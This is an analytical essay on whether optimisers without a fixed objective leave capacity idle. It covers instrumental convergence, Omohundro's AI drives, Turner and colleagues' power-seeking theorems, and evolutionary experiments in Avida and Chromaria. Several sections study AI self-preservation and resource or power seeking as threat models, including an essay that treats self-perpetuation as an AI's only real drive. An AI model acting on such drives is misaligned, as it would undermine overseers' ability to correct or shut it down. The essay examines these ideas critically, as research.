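# Does optimisation without a fixed objective leave capacity idle? Evidence from open-ended evolution, novelty search and quality-diversity

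## The claim and the terms it depends on

An optimiser is a procedure that searches through many candidates (designs, programs, courses of action) and keeps those that do better by some measure. Usually the measure is a fixed objective, meaning that somebody sets it before the search begins and leaves it unchanged until the end. Over several decades, researchers in artificial life and machine learning have built systems that deliberately lack a fixed objective. Some consist of programs that copy themselves inside a computer's memory. Others reward a behaviour only for differing from earlier behaviour, or let each candidate's success depend on its current rivals.

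These systems are relevant to an argument that comes mostly from debates about artificial intelligence, although it would apply to any optimiser. The argument is that an optimiser without a specified target has no reason to become efficient or to grow, and so leaves capacity idle. Capacity here means anything the system could use, such as processor time, memory, energy, parts of its own structure, or trials in a search.

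### The argument step by step

Efficiency and growth are means to other ends. A faster program or a larger memory helps with nearly any goal, which is why Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, expected goal-seeking systems to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out to state the same idea formally.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence holds that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources. Intermediate goals are means to final ones. As Drexler (2026) points out in *The Resource Frame*, the thesis therefore applies only to systems that actually pursue final goals, a condition that many discussions drop.

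Without a final goal, there is no basis for ranking a frugal way of running above a wasteful one, or a large system above a small one. *No basic AI drives*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a blunt version of this argument: "There is nothing fundamentally rational about achieving goals efficiently and quickly." Its example is a machine instructed to reach Africa, but not how or when. Nothing in those instructions favours a faster route over waiting for continental drift. If nothing favours efficiency or growth, neither will come about except by luck, and capacity will stay idle.

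This claim is easy to confuse with a cruder one, that a system without a goal does nothing at all. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, writes that today's language models, if nobody asks them anything, will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". That may be true, but it is poor evidence either way, because developers trained those models on a fixed objective, and an unprompted model does nothing because nobody is running it. A system without a goal can also still act. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* observes that a program can act simply because its programmer wrote it to act. One reply in the LessWrong thread adds that a chess program with two equally good ways to mate just plays, say, the first one it found, without needing a preference between them.

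In the stronger version of the argument, a system without an end may be as active as anyone likes, but it has no tendency to accumulate savings or gains in size. When a thrifty variant and a wasteful one both appear, nothing makes the thrifty one more common. *Against Instrumental Convergence* makes a related claim about systems that only have to pass a test. It argues that a search for minds able to run a paperclip factory will find minds that run it only well enough to pass.

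The argument is weakest at the word "favours". In the first two steps, an end is something an agent has. In the third, favouring can happen without an agent, because some variants may leave more copies than others. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) makes the same distinction. It argues that a designed intelligence that can rewrite its own measure of success ends up inert, whereas anything inside an evolutionary process has an implicit measure, persistence. A single agent that leaves no copies raises separate questions about rational choice. For a population, the third step depends on whether the variant that uses fewer resources, or the larger one, in fact leaves more copies.

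### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is an optimiser modelled on natural selection. It can be used, for example, to evolve a small neural network that steers a robot in a maze. The network is a set of weighted connections that turn sensor readings into motor commands. The programmer starts with a population of perhaps 100 networks with random weights and lets each steer the robot for a fixed time. In the selection step, the algorithm copies some networks and discards the rest. The copies vary because mutation alters a few weights at random and crossover joins parts of two parents in one offspring. The cycle then repeats with the new population, often for hundreds of generations.

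In the standard version, a fitness function gives every candidate network a score that decides whether it reproduces. For the maze, *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) suggests scoring the robot by how close it is to the goal when time runs out. Most such algorithms converge on whatever scores highest, according to *A summary of the prevalence of Genetic Algorithms in Bioinformatics* (2020), which contrasts them with natural evolution, where there is no explicit objective. The function normally stays fixed because the customer specified the engineer's target, so the search may not change it. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* compares this target to a term in a contract. In nature, what counts as fit changes when the environment changes, and sometimes because the species itself has changed.

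Biologists use "fitness" to mean the ability to survive and reproduce, while programmers use it to mean a score that determines which individuals reproduce. A system without a fitness function has no such score, but its members may still differ greatly in how many offspring they leave.

The third step of the argument can be stated exactly. Let *p* be a variant's share of the population and *w* the average number of copies each of its members leaves per generation. Chance aside, its share in the next generation is *p* × *w* / *W*, where *W* is the average of *w* over the whole population. Suppose a thrifty and a wasteful variant each start with half the population, and their members leave on average 1.1 and 0.9 copies respectively. The thrifty variant's share rises to 55 per cent after one generation, about 60 after two and 98 after twenty. If both variants leave the same number of copies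 on average, their shares change only by chance, which biologists call drift. For populations, the claim is that without a fixed objective, *w* does not depend on the resources a variant uses or on its size.

### Four things that "no fixed objective" can mean

Whether that is true depends on what settles *w* instead, and here writers use one phrase for quite different arrangements.

Sometimes they mean that there is no selection at all, so every candidate has the same chance of leaving offspring and the population drifts. The third step is then true by definition, but the conclusion does not follow so easily, because a drifting population still changes. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard et al., 2019) notes that open-endedness, roughly the continued production of new forms, can also occur in artificial systems that seem free of selection.

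More often, selection is implicit, meaning that it happens without anyone scoring the candidates. *Models of Extinction* defines artificial life as simulations that mimic natural selection without a selection regime imposed from outside. Usually this is done by making the candidates copy themselves. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, quotes the biologist Thomas Ray, who built Tierra, an early world of self-copying programs. Ray argued that if the simulator chooses the parents, organisms are not "free to invent their own fitness functions". *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* describes fitness as emerging from what the members of the population do to each other, which requires the candidates to replicate themselves. *How Information Evolves* (2026) loosens that requirement. It describes a process in which patterns that persist longer are sampled more often,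 and this weighting acts as an implicit fitness function.

Under implicit selection, *w* depends on resource use whenever resource use slows copying. If one program needs 80 processor cycles to copy itself and another needs 40, then with equal processor time and room to expand, the second doubles its numbers twice in the time the first doubles once. This happens even though nobody set speed as an objective. The third step therefore fails for resource use that delays copying, though it may well hold for resource use that does not.

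The designer of an artificial world can build in a pressure towards leanness without setting a task or a single score. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) describes a platform for evolution without a fitness function, where part of each organism's metabolic energy use is proportional to its genome length raised to the power 1.5. Doubling the length nearly triples that part. To survive, organisms must also compete on energy efficiency and resource acquisition. Taylor reports a more general worry that the programmer always supplies some part of reproduction, though he thinks the extent depends on how the world separates organisms from their environment.

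A third arrangement still scores each candidate, but the behaviours that score well change during the search. In novelty search, for instance, a candidate scores well if its behaviour differs from what the search has already found, so the same behaviour scores lower once similar ones have accumulated. The rule for computing the score stays fixed, but no behaviour is a final goal. The designer still has to choose which differences count. If the search compares only the robot's end position, the score does not take into account how much energy the robot used to get there, and *w* will not respond to energy savings.

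The mildest departure from a fixed objective replaces one global contest with many local ones. Candidates compete only within a niche, which may be a local environment or a group of candidates that behave alike. For example, a system might keep the fastest robot to finish in each of a maze's twenty rooms. Speed is a fixed measure within each room, but the system doesn't rank robots from different rooms against each other, so a slow robot survives if it is the only one to reach a remote room. The system favours speed but no particular room, and whether it counts as lacking a fixed objective is partly a matter of taste.

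### What can be idle

"Idle capacity" is just as ambiguous. It means capacity that is available and unused, but different things can go unused, and each needs its own measurement.

| Kind of idle capacity | What goes unused | Small example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The ability to act | A robot with working motors stands still until time runs out | Record what the system does |
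| Structural | Parts of the system | A network has 50 connections, and 30 of them never affect the motors | Remove a part and see whether behaviour changes |
| Of resources | Time, memory or energy | A memory has room for 1,000 programs and holds 200 | Compare the amount spent with the amount available |
| Of search | Trials | Of 1,000 new candidates, 950 end at a spot the search already knows | Count the trials that yield something new |

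Efficiency means using fewer resources for the same result, as when a program evolves to copy itself in 40 cycles instead of 80. Growth can mean an increase in numbers (200 programs become 1,000), in size (a program of 80 instructions becomes one of 120) or in complexity (a program that could only copy itself acquires a way to detect its neighbours). Efficiency and these kinds of growth can move in opposite directions. A program that picks up useless instructions grows in size but becomes less efficient. If it later sheds them, it shrinks but copies faster, so its numbers rise. Once the memory is full, numbers stop rising, but programs can still become more efficient.

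Greater efficiency can even leave capacity idle. If a robot learns to cross the maze on half its battery and nothing uses the other half, the charge it used to waste now sits unused. Anyone who treats "inefficient" and "idle" as near synonyms will misread such a case.

A system can be busy in one sense and idle in another. The relation between genomes and behaviour shows this most plainly. Lehman and Stanley stress that a great many different networks lead the robot to the same end position. A search can therefore keep mutating networks, use every processor cycle it has and move its robots constantly around the maze, while nearly every trial ends where earlier trials ended. Such a system has no idle resources and no behavioural idleness, but its search is almost wholly idle.

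Sharma uses two measures to draw a related distinction. The first is the fraction of genetic changes still present after 500 generations, which indicates whether evolution is having any lasting effect. The second is the complexity of the forms that the genomes produce, which Sharma estimates with a compression routine. The less a form's description can be compressed, the more complex the form. A rising trend in complexity indicates that evolution has a direction. A population may score well on the first measure and show no trend on the second if genetic changes keep persisting but the forms become no more complex.

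### What would count as evidence

One test of the third step puts two variants into a system without a fixed objective. The variants behave alike and differ only in the resources they need to run. If over many runs the variant that needs less spreads no more often than it would with parents picked at random, the system exerts no pressure toward efficiency, which supports the third step. Evidence for the conclusion must also show that some capacity stays unused that the same system would have used with a fixed objective and the same budget. Without that comparison, the capacity might be unused only because the system can't use it.

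A steady fall in the resources used per result would count against the claim. So would a steady rise in numbers, size or complexity, provided the trend is stronger than when parents are chosen at random. The designer's rules must also not produce the trend themselves. If a world like Sharma's produced short genomes, its penalty on length could explain them, so they would be little evidence of what happens when nobody sets a target.

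Growth in complexity is the hardest observation to interpret. Lehman and Stanley recount biologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that the upper limit of complexity in nature rose through drift away from a fixed minimum, the least complexity with which a cell can reproduce. If every lineage starts at one unit and then gains or loses a unit with equal chance, but none can fall below one, about half will have two units after one round and the average will be 1.5, even though being larger has no advantage. If the added units do any work, such growth is evidence against the conclusion that capacity stays idle, but it does not affect the third step, because nothing favoured the growth. If they do no work, the growth has added only structural idleness.

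## Whether an agent without a goal has a reason to save or gain resources

An agent that works alone and leaves no copies has no *w* to measure, so for a single agent the argument has to be about reasons. The argument is that an agent without a goal has no reason to save or gain resources, and that its capacity will therefore stay idle. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, supports the premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

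### When every outcome is worth the same

Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to every outcome. To find an action's expected utility, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A rational agent takes an action with the highest expected utility. If the agent values all outcomes equally, *U* assigns each the same number *c*. Because the probabilities add up to 1, every action then has an expected utility of *c*.

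A robot with a charged battery could stand still, tidy the room, build a second battery or spin its wheels until the charge runs out. If *U* is constant, all four actions are optimal, so the robot has no reason to save energy or gain more, and no reason to avoid doing either. What it does depends on how its program breaks ties. If the program picks at random, the robot stands still one time in four. If the program takes the first action on a list, whoever put the list in order has chosen the action.

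An agent with nothing to gain has a reason to do nothing only if it prefers to use less energy, and that preference is already a goal. An agent might also never compare outcomes at all, rather than judge them equal. The result is much the same, since no action is then worse than any other.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions, where an agent is indifferent to a region if the agent's utility doesn't depend on that region's state. They prove two theorems about an agent that can extract resources from such a region without permanent loss. The first is that at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The second is that every optimal strategy does so if the resources allow a strictly better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them. The second theorem never applies to an agent that is indifferent to every region, because no outcome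 is strictly better for it than another. Such an agent could take all the resources available to it or none of them, and either strategy would be optimal.

In their worked example, the change is abrupt. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent can burn a bit, permanently spoiling it, to gain a unit of energy that it can use to flip another bit. The agent wants as many ones as possible, but gives each region its own weight, and one region has a weight of zero. As long as the other regions contain enough zeros to flip, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the zero-weight region, or all but one. Dividing every weight by a million would leave the same strategies optimal, but setting every weight to zero would make all strategies optimal, from burning everything to halting at the first step. In this model, an agent with a very weak goal therefore behaves like one with a strong goal,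 and we can't infer from its behaviour what an agent with no goal would do.

### Where the case for resource drives assumes a goal

Omohundro called the tendencies he described in 2008 drives because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a fuller derivation, using a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. More of either lets it win more games, so it acquires a subgoal of getting them. It also has reason to get them early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them first.

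The argument for efficiency is that a one-time use of resources can bring a lasting saving. If a better search algorithm takes 100 seconds of computing to find and saves one second per game, the robot recovers that time after 100 games and saves another second in every later game. Omohundro adds a "resource balance principle" for dividing resources among the robot's parts, under which one more unit of a resource should add the same expected utility whichever part receives it. If an extra gigabyte of memory would lead to more wins in the library of openings than in the search routine, the robot should move memory to the library until the difference disappears.

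With a constant utility function, each of these steps fails. An extra gigabyte adds no utility wherever it is used, so every division of the memory satisfies the balance principle, including one that leaves all of it empty. Neither the 100 seconds the robot spends nor the savings it gains change its utility. Omohundro openly assumes that the agent has a goal. His one-sentence version of the self-preservation argument, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), starts with "If your goal is to play good chess".

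Consistency removes conflicts between an agent's preferences but doesn't supply any preferences, so it doesn't give the agent a goal, though part of Omohundro's case might seem to suggest that it does. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and energy without improving its position by its own values, and rivals can exploit its inconsistency. Agents avoid this if they act as though they maximise the expectation of some utility function, so Omohundro expects systems that improve themselves to end up doing so. But an agent with a constant utility function also meets that standard. It is indifferent between the three cities, so its preferences don't form a cycle. A swindler could take everything it owns, but it would be no worse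 off by its own values, which are the ones Omohundro uses to judge exploitation.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is equally open about assuming that the agent has a goal. He words the instrumental convergence thesis in terms of what helps an agent to realise its goal. His argument for self-preservation, for example, begins with an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future, because an agent that still exists then can do more to achieve it. Bostrom values the thesis as a way to predict an agent's behaviour when an observer knows almost nothing about its final goals, but the prediction still depends on the agent having them. Suppose 100 agents have secret goals, 90 of which require electricity. An observer who knows none of the goals can still predict that a given agent will probably look for electricity, but would have no basis for that prediction if the agents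 had no goals.

Even having a goal doesn't guarantee that an agent will seek resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, but none towards acquiring resources as such. Something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its purpose by stockpiling supplies first. Resources are mostly valuable for what they allow later, so Gallow's results on sequences of choices matter more here than those on one-off decisions. He assumes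 throughout that the agent has desires, but notes that a lot of existing technology performs tasks without any.

### What a result about most reward functions covers

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of the convergence thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function represents the goal by assigning a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximises reward over time.

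Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to a room that it can never leave. The right path leads to a hall with two more rooms, and the robot can enter either one and stay there. Suppose also that one of the three rooms has a reward of 1, everywhere else has a reward of 0, and we judge the robot by its long-run average reward. Going right is then optimal for two of the three possible placements of the reward.

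Turner and colleagues generalise this by taking any reward function and considering every way to shuffle its values among the states. For every shuffle that makes left strictly better, there is a matching one that makes right strictly better, so at least as many shuffles favour right as favour left. They use "most reward functions" to mean most of these shuffles, and they point out that this isn't an estimate of which goals people are likely to build into machines.

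They define an agent's power in a state as the reward it could obtain from then on, averaged over many reward functions. If the reward in each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a robot locked in one room can expect a reward of 1/2. A robot that can choose between two rooms can expect 2/3, because it can take the larger of the two rewards. The measure is related to empowerment, which some researchers use as a training signal for learning agents.

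If every state has the same reward *c*, shuffling the rewards changes nothing. Left and right are both optimal, and the robot receives *c* on average even if it locks itself in. The theorem still holds, but only because neither direction is better than the other under any shuffle. It describes how optimal behaviour is distributed across different goals, so it can't be used to predict what happens when there is no goal.

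The result also shows less about resources and idling than the paper's title may suggest. Turner and colleagues prove it for optimal policies in finite environments, and they only conjecture that such policies tend to accumulate resources. They conclude that robots which maximise average reward tend not to end up standing in any one particular spot, such as the centre of a room, but such a robot could still stand idle somewhere else. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement that behaviour be optimal. It covers a wide range of decision procedures that a change of parameter can redirect to different outcomes, though these procedures still need something to aim at.

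### An agent that doesn't know its goal yet

An agent without a specified goal does have a reason to gain resources in one case. Suppose it will learn its goal tomorrow, and each of four goals is equally likely. Achieving the goal is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. If the agent idles today, it will be able to achieve only one of the four, so idling is worth 0.25. If it builds a tool, it will be able to achieve three of them. Building the tool subtracts 0.1, so this option is worth 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. The agent should build the tool, and building would still be better than idling with any deduction below 0.5.

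Economists call this kind of advantage option value. Turner and colleagues use the same idea when they average over reward functions to define power, except that here the uncertainty is the agent's own. The advantage also depends on the chance, *q*, that a goal will arrive. The tool's expected benefit is 0.5*q*, before subtracting the loss of 0.1 from building it. If the loss consists of materials that only the later goal would need, it matters only if a goal arrives, and the tool's advantage is 0.4*q*. If the agent already dislikes the effort of building, it bears the loss whether or not a goal arrives, and the advantage is 0.5*q* − 0.1.

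| Chance that a goal arrives (*q*) | Advantage of the tool if the cost matters only to the later goal | Advantage if the agent minds the cost anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

If no goal will ever arrive, the advantage disappears in both columns. In the middle column, building and idling are tied again, so the agent may do either. In the right-hand column, the agent should idle, but only because it has had a goal all along, which is to avoid effort.

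The example also assumes that the agent cares today about a goal it will only have tomorrow. If it is indifferent until the goal arrives, it has no reason to prepare, whatever the value of *q*. But an agent that prepares to serve whatever goal it receives already has a general aim, with the details still unspecified.

Option value can also be a reason to leave capacity idle. Suppose the agent has enough materials for any one of the four goals, but only one. If it uses them today on a guess, it succeeds with probability 0.25, whereas it is certain to succeed if it waits until it knows the goal. It is therefore rational to acquire the tool and leave the materials unused until then. The agent grows and holds idle resources at the same time, both for a goal it expects to have. Turner and colleagues describe a similar case in which a robot crossing a room tends to avoid immediately breaking a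 vase because that would reduce its options.

### Bengio and LeCun on prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern neural networks, disagreed in early 2026 about whether AI systems need goals. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reprints a statement in which LeCun summarises what Bengio said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that February. According to LeCun, Bengio wants AI systems to make predictions without having any goal, like an idealised human scientist, because goals would give them drives and desires that would bias them in possibly dangerous ways. LeCun disagrees, writing, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He would build systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within safety constraints.

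That fits his earlier proposals. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective". In Shaastra's interview *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he describes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and measures how well each result satisfies a task objective. In the Delhi statement he also calls large language models unsafe because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. Since developers do train these models on an objective, predicting text, he must mean that they have no objective governing what they do in use.

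LeCun's claim about usefulness is too strong as a claim about the system alone. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), he describes using a model that predicts the properties of chemical compounds as a design tool. A search runs the model on possible interventions until it finds one that gives the property the chemist wants. He adds that a predictive model can be accurate enough and much faster to compute than a traditional one, which makes it useful even before anyone adds a search. The model counts as useful only if someone has an objective, but that can be the user. The chemist may then have a reason to buy faster computers even though the model has no reason to gain them.

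This doesn't settle the question in Bengio's favour. A system that could act in the world to make its predictions more accurate would have a goal in Omohundro's sense, and his argument would apply to it because better predictions usually take more data and computing power. The proposal LeCun describes avoids this argument only if developers use accuracy to train the system and the system never acts in order to improve its accuracy.

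### Self-perpetuation as the only drive

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freestone argues that the discussion has final and instrumental goals the wrong way round. On the usual account, an AI that manages someone's diary tries to stay switched on because it can't manage the diary otherwise. Freestone puts survival first. He argues that anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, along with whatever else it was doing, so its other apparent goals last only if they help it survive. If anything deserves to be called a goal, in his view, it is self-perpetuation. He admits that the underlying principle is a tautology.

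The tautology doesn't show that every lasting agent has a goal, or that every such agent has some reason to look after its resources, though both would follow from Freestone's view. A system may need to survive in order to act without being directed at survival, just as a violinist has to breathe to play but doesn't play in order to breathe. The system may last because its owner keeps it plugged in. Freestone also lists cases in which behaviour undermines survival, such as predators that exhaust their prey and parasites so virulent that they die out with their hosts. We can infer what is likely to be left after a long time from the tendency of unfit things to vanish, but not what any particular agent has a reason to do now.

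His best example suggests instead that natural selection can produce efficient systems without producing agents that have any reason to be efficient. Certain bacteria live and glow in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each releases a little of a signalling protein, and makes the protein that produces light only when the signal around it is strong, which means that many others are close by. A bacterium drifting in open water therefore makes no light. The bacterium regulates this capacity well, but we don't need to suppose that it has reasons for doing so. As Freestone says, natural selection is mindless and can't look ahead.

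The same could happen to machines that are indifferent to everything. Suppose two robots have constant utility functions, so they value every action equally, but one is programmed to break ties by visiting the charger and the other by standing still. After a week, only the first robot is still running. If their owner builds new robots by copying whichever ones still work, the habit of recharging will spread, even though none of the robots has ever had a reason to recharge. Among self-copying programs, selection acts on such differences without an owner.

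Selection produces efficiency in fewer cases than reasoning does. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro said that evolution and economic competition can only put pressure on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas an agent examining its own design can also consider weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. For example, an agent that expects to have a goal tomorrow will spend 0.1 on the tool today. Under selection, a variant that builds the tool while it is still useless leaves fewer copies than one that doesn't, and may die out before the tool could have helped.

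## What happens when selection is absent or stops at a pass mark

A useless part that slows copying reduces the number of copies its carrier leaves, but selection doesn't always remove it. Chance also affects which variants survive, and in a small population it can outweigh a small advantage from losing the part. Some designers switch selection off, or let every candidate that reaches a minimum standard reproduce. Losing a useless part may then give a candidate no advantage.

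### When selection removes an unused part

In a population of 1,000 equally good self-copying programs, each program in the next generation is a copy of a random parent, so some parents leave two or three copies and others leave none. Eventually every program descends from the same one of the original 1,000. Any mutation that ancestor carried has then reached fixation, meaning the whole population has it. Each of the original programs is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a new mutation that doesn't affect copying has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fixation.

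Mutations that speed up copying do better. Let *N* be the number of programs and *s* a mutant's advantage, so that a mutant with *s* = 0.01 leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than the others. The geneticist Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, calculated how often such a mutant takes over. If *x* is the mutant's share of the population, selection raises *x* by about *s* × *x*(1 − *x*) per generation, while chance scatters the result around that average. In a haploid population, where each member carries one copy of each gene, the variance of the scatter is *x*(1 − *x*)/*N*. For a mutant that starts with share *p*, these two quantities lead to a fixation probability of

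(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

A new mutation starts as a single copy, so *p* is 1/*N* and the probability becomes

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

If copying time is proportional to length, a mutation that deletes one instruction that does nothing shortens copying time by about 1 per cent in a program of 100 instructions, but only 0.01 per cent in a program of 10,000.

| Advantage of the deletion | Chance of fixation, *N* = 1,000 | Compared with a neutral deletion, *N* = 1,000 | Compared with a neutral deletion, *N* = 100,000 |
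|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 19.8 times | 1,980 times |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 2.3 times | 200 times |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.1 times | 20 times |
| None | 0.10% | 1 | 1 |

In a population of 1,000, selection therefore strongly favours removing useless instructions from the short program and barely affects the long one. The long program may contain far more of them, but each has too small an effect for selection to act on. Selection becomes ineffective roughly when *s* falls below 1/*N*, a limit the geneticist Michael Lynch calls the drift barrier. A larger population lowers the barrier, so selection can act on the same saving of 0.01 per cent among 100,000 programs.

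Even the deletion that saves 1 per cent disappears 98 times out of 100, usually while only a few programs carry it, so on average it has to arise about 50 times before it takes over. The post *fixation of new alleles* works through a case with the same *Ns* of 10. The mutant has an even chance of taking over once it makes up 3.5 per cent of the population, which here is 35 programs out of 1,000.

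The formula also covers insertions of useless code, for which *s* is negative. In a population of 1,000 programs, an insertion that lowers fitness by 1 per cent fixes about once in 24 billion attempts. An insertion that lowers it by 0.01 per cent fixes 0.9 times as often as a neutral one, and a deletion that raises it by the same amount fixes only about 1.2 times as often as that insertion. If such insertions arise one and a half times as often as such deletions, the program will grow longer even though the added code lowers fitness. When the effects on fitness are this small, whether unused parts accumulate depends on the relative rates of insertion and deletion.

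Without selection, *s* is zero for every mutation, including those that destroy something useful. A mutation that disables a robot's steering then has the same chance of fixation as one that removes a dead connection. Most random changes to a working mechanism damage it, so a population without selection gradually loses its abilities rather than just leaving them unused.

### Whether parts grow apart by themselves

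Drift can also add diversity and complexity, according to the "zero-force evolutionary law" that the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed in *Biology's First Law* (2010). The law holds that both tend to increase wherever there is variation and heredity, unless selection or some constraint prevents it. They illustrate this with a new picket fence whose pickets are all alike. Over the years one picket chips, another stains and a third warps, so the pickets come to differ although nothing has favoured the differences.

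Suppose an organism has two identical limbs, and the length of each follows a random walk, moving one unit up or down with equal chance in each generation. After *n* generations the expected squared difference between their lengths is 2*n*. After 50 generations it is 100, so the typical difference is about 10 units. Gould's account of rising complexity depends on a minimum below which nothing can fall, but this divergence doesn't require one.

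McShea and Brandon define complexity as the degree to which parts differ, whether or not the differences are useful. Their law therefore concerns growth in these differences, not efficiency. For example, two limbs of different lengths may serve an animal worse than two equal ones. If the law is right, a system without selection will accumulate differences, but most of them may be useless.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and several co-authors argued in 2012 that the name is wrong because mutation and drift are themselves causes of evolution. Without any such causes, they said, diversity and complexity would not change. For artificial systems this dispute is mainly about labels, since their designers nearly always include mutation.

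The law's scope matters more here, because parts can't keep diverging if their sizes have limits, and parts that start out as different as possible can only become more alike. Drift also removes variety within a single population. Without new mutations to replace the loss, the chance that two random members of a population of 1,000 haploid programs differ at a neutral position falls by 0.1 per cent per generation and halves in about 700 generations. The programs may therefore become more alike even as the parts within each one diverge.

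### Genome size in Avida

Avida, a platform in which self-copying programs compete for processor time, lets researchers observe how selection and mutation together affect genome size. Researchers started each population from an ancestor of 20 instructions and let it evolve for 200,000 generations, held at 3,600 programs. They ran 100 populations at each of six copying-error rates, from 0.0025 to 0.1 per instruction. Insertions and deletions arose equally often, so the balance of mutations didn't obviously favour longer or shorter genomes.

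Genomes grew longer at lower error rates, with a rank correlation of −0.72 between error rate and length. In another 40 populations, the researchers changed the error rate halfway through. Long genomes shrank after a switch from the lowest rate to the highest, and short ones grew after the opposite switch.

Growth was an advantage because Avida gives extra processor time to programs that perform certain logic calculations. A new calculation multiplies a program's claim on processor time by between 2 and 32, which can easily outweigh the time needed to copy a few more instructions. At the lowest error rate, insertions supplied spare instructions that later mutations could turn into a new calculation. In 87 per cent of cases where a new calculation appeared, an insertion had occurred among the previous 20 ancestors, compared with 60 per cent for deletions. Some of the added instructions were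 thus idle at first and came into use later.

At high error rates, every working instruction is one more place where an error can do damage. A program of 20 instructions, all working, copies itself perfectly 95 per cent of the time at the lowest error rate, but only 12 per cent of the time at the highest. With 100 instructions, the figures are 78 per cent and about 0.003 per cent. The genomes that evolved at high rates were short and dense, and a single instruction often served several calculations.

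Selection favoured long genomes in some conditions and short ones in others, although nobody set a target length in these experiments. The rewards for calculations were a fixed measure of success, so the growth in genome length isn't evidence about systems that lack one. The pressure from copying errors is more general, since it arises wherever copies are imperfect and some instructions matter. But an error in an instruction that does nothing is usually harmless, so this pressure limits how much code a program relies on more than how much useless code it carries.

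### Pass marks

Some designers use a minimal criterion, a pass mark that candidates must meet to reproduce but get no reward for exceeding. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) traces the idea to minimal criteria novelty search, an algorithm that Lehman and Stanley published in 2010. Plain novelty search had worked for robots in a closed maze, but it worked poorly when robots could leave the maze, because there were endless new places to end up. Lehman and Stanley therefore excluded robots that failed a minimum standard, such as staying inside the maze, and ranked the rest by novelty.

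*Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) introduced Chromaria, an artificial world that also drops the ranking. Its creatures are coloured shapes steered by neural networks. Each has up to 200 time steps to find a spot whose colours resemble its own and plant itself there. If the colours match closely enough, the creature joins a queue of parents and eventually reproduces; otherwise, the program removes it. Planted bodies stay in the world, so new colours create new places for later creatures to plant themselves.

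Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions for open-ended evolution. Creatures must meet a nontrivial pass mark to reproduce, new creatures must open up new ways to pass, creatures must determine for themselves where and how they interact with the world, and nothing may cap their potential size or complexity. To test the second condition, Soros and Stanley stopped the creatures from sensing one another, so that planted bodies no longer offered new opportunities. They ran five normal and five restricted populations in each of two differently coloured worlds, for 50,000 reproductions. In one world, the variance of the creatures' positions, which measures how varied their paths were, averaged about 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the restricted runs. In the other, the averages were about 1,579 and 625. All of the normal populations but none of the restricted ones spread beyond their starting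 area.

In the 2016 experiment, Soros and colleagues varied the pass mark. They divided the possible colourings into 216 groups and counted how many groups each run visited over 350,000 reproductions.

| Colour match needed to reproduce | Runs | Average number of colour groups visited, out of 216 | Share of creatures that planted successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Rose over time |
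| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Rose over time |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | Rose over time |
| No pass mark | 10 | 216 | Fell to zero |

With any pass mark, the success rate roughly doubled during a run. Without one, every population lost the ability to plant, even though the program would have accepted any request to plant. Crashing into walls became common. The creatures still moved and their colours still varied, but no new bodies appeared, so the world stopped changing. These runs looked as productive as those with the most lenient pass mark when judged only by the number of colours.

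The strictest pass mark left capacity idle in a different way. Creatures learned to plant more reliably, but most of their trials stayed near the original magenta and blue, and the search never reached three-quarters of the colour groups. Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. Their evidence supports this for Chromaria, though all 50 runs started from the same creature in the same world.

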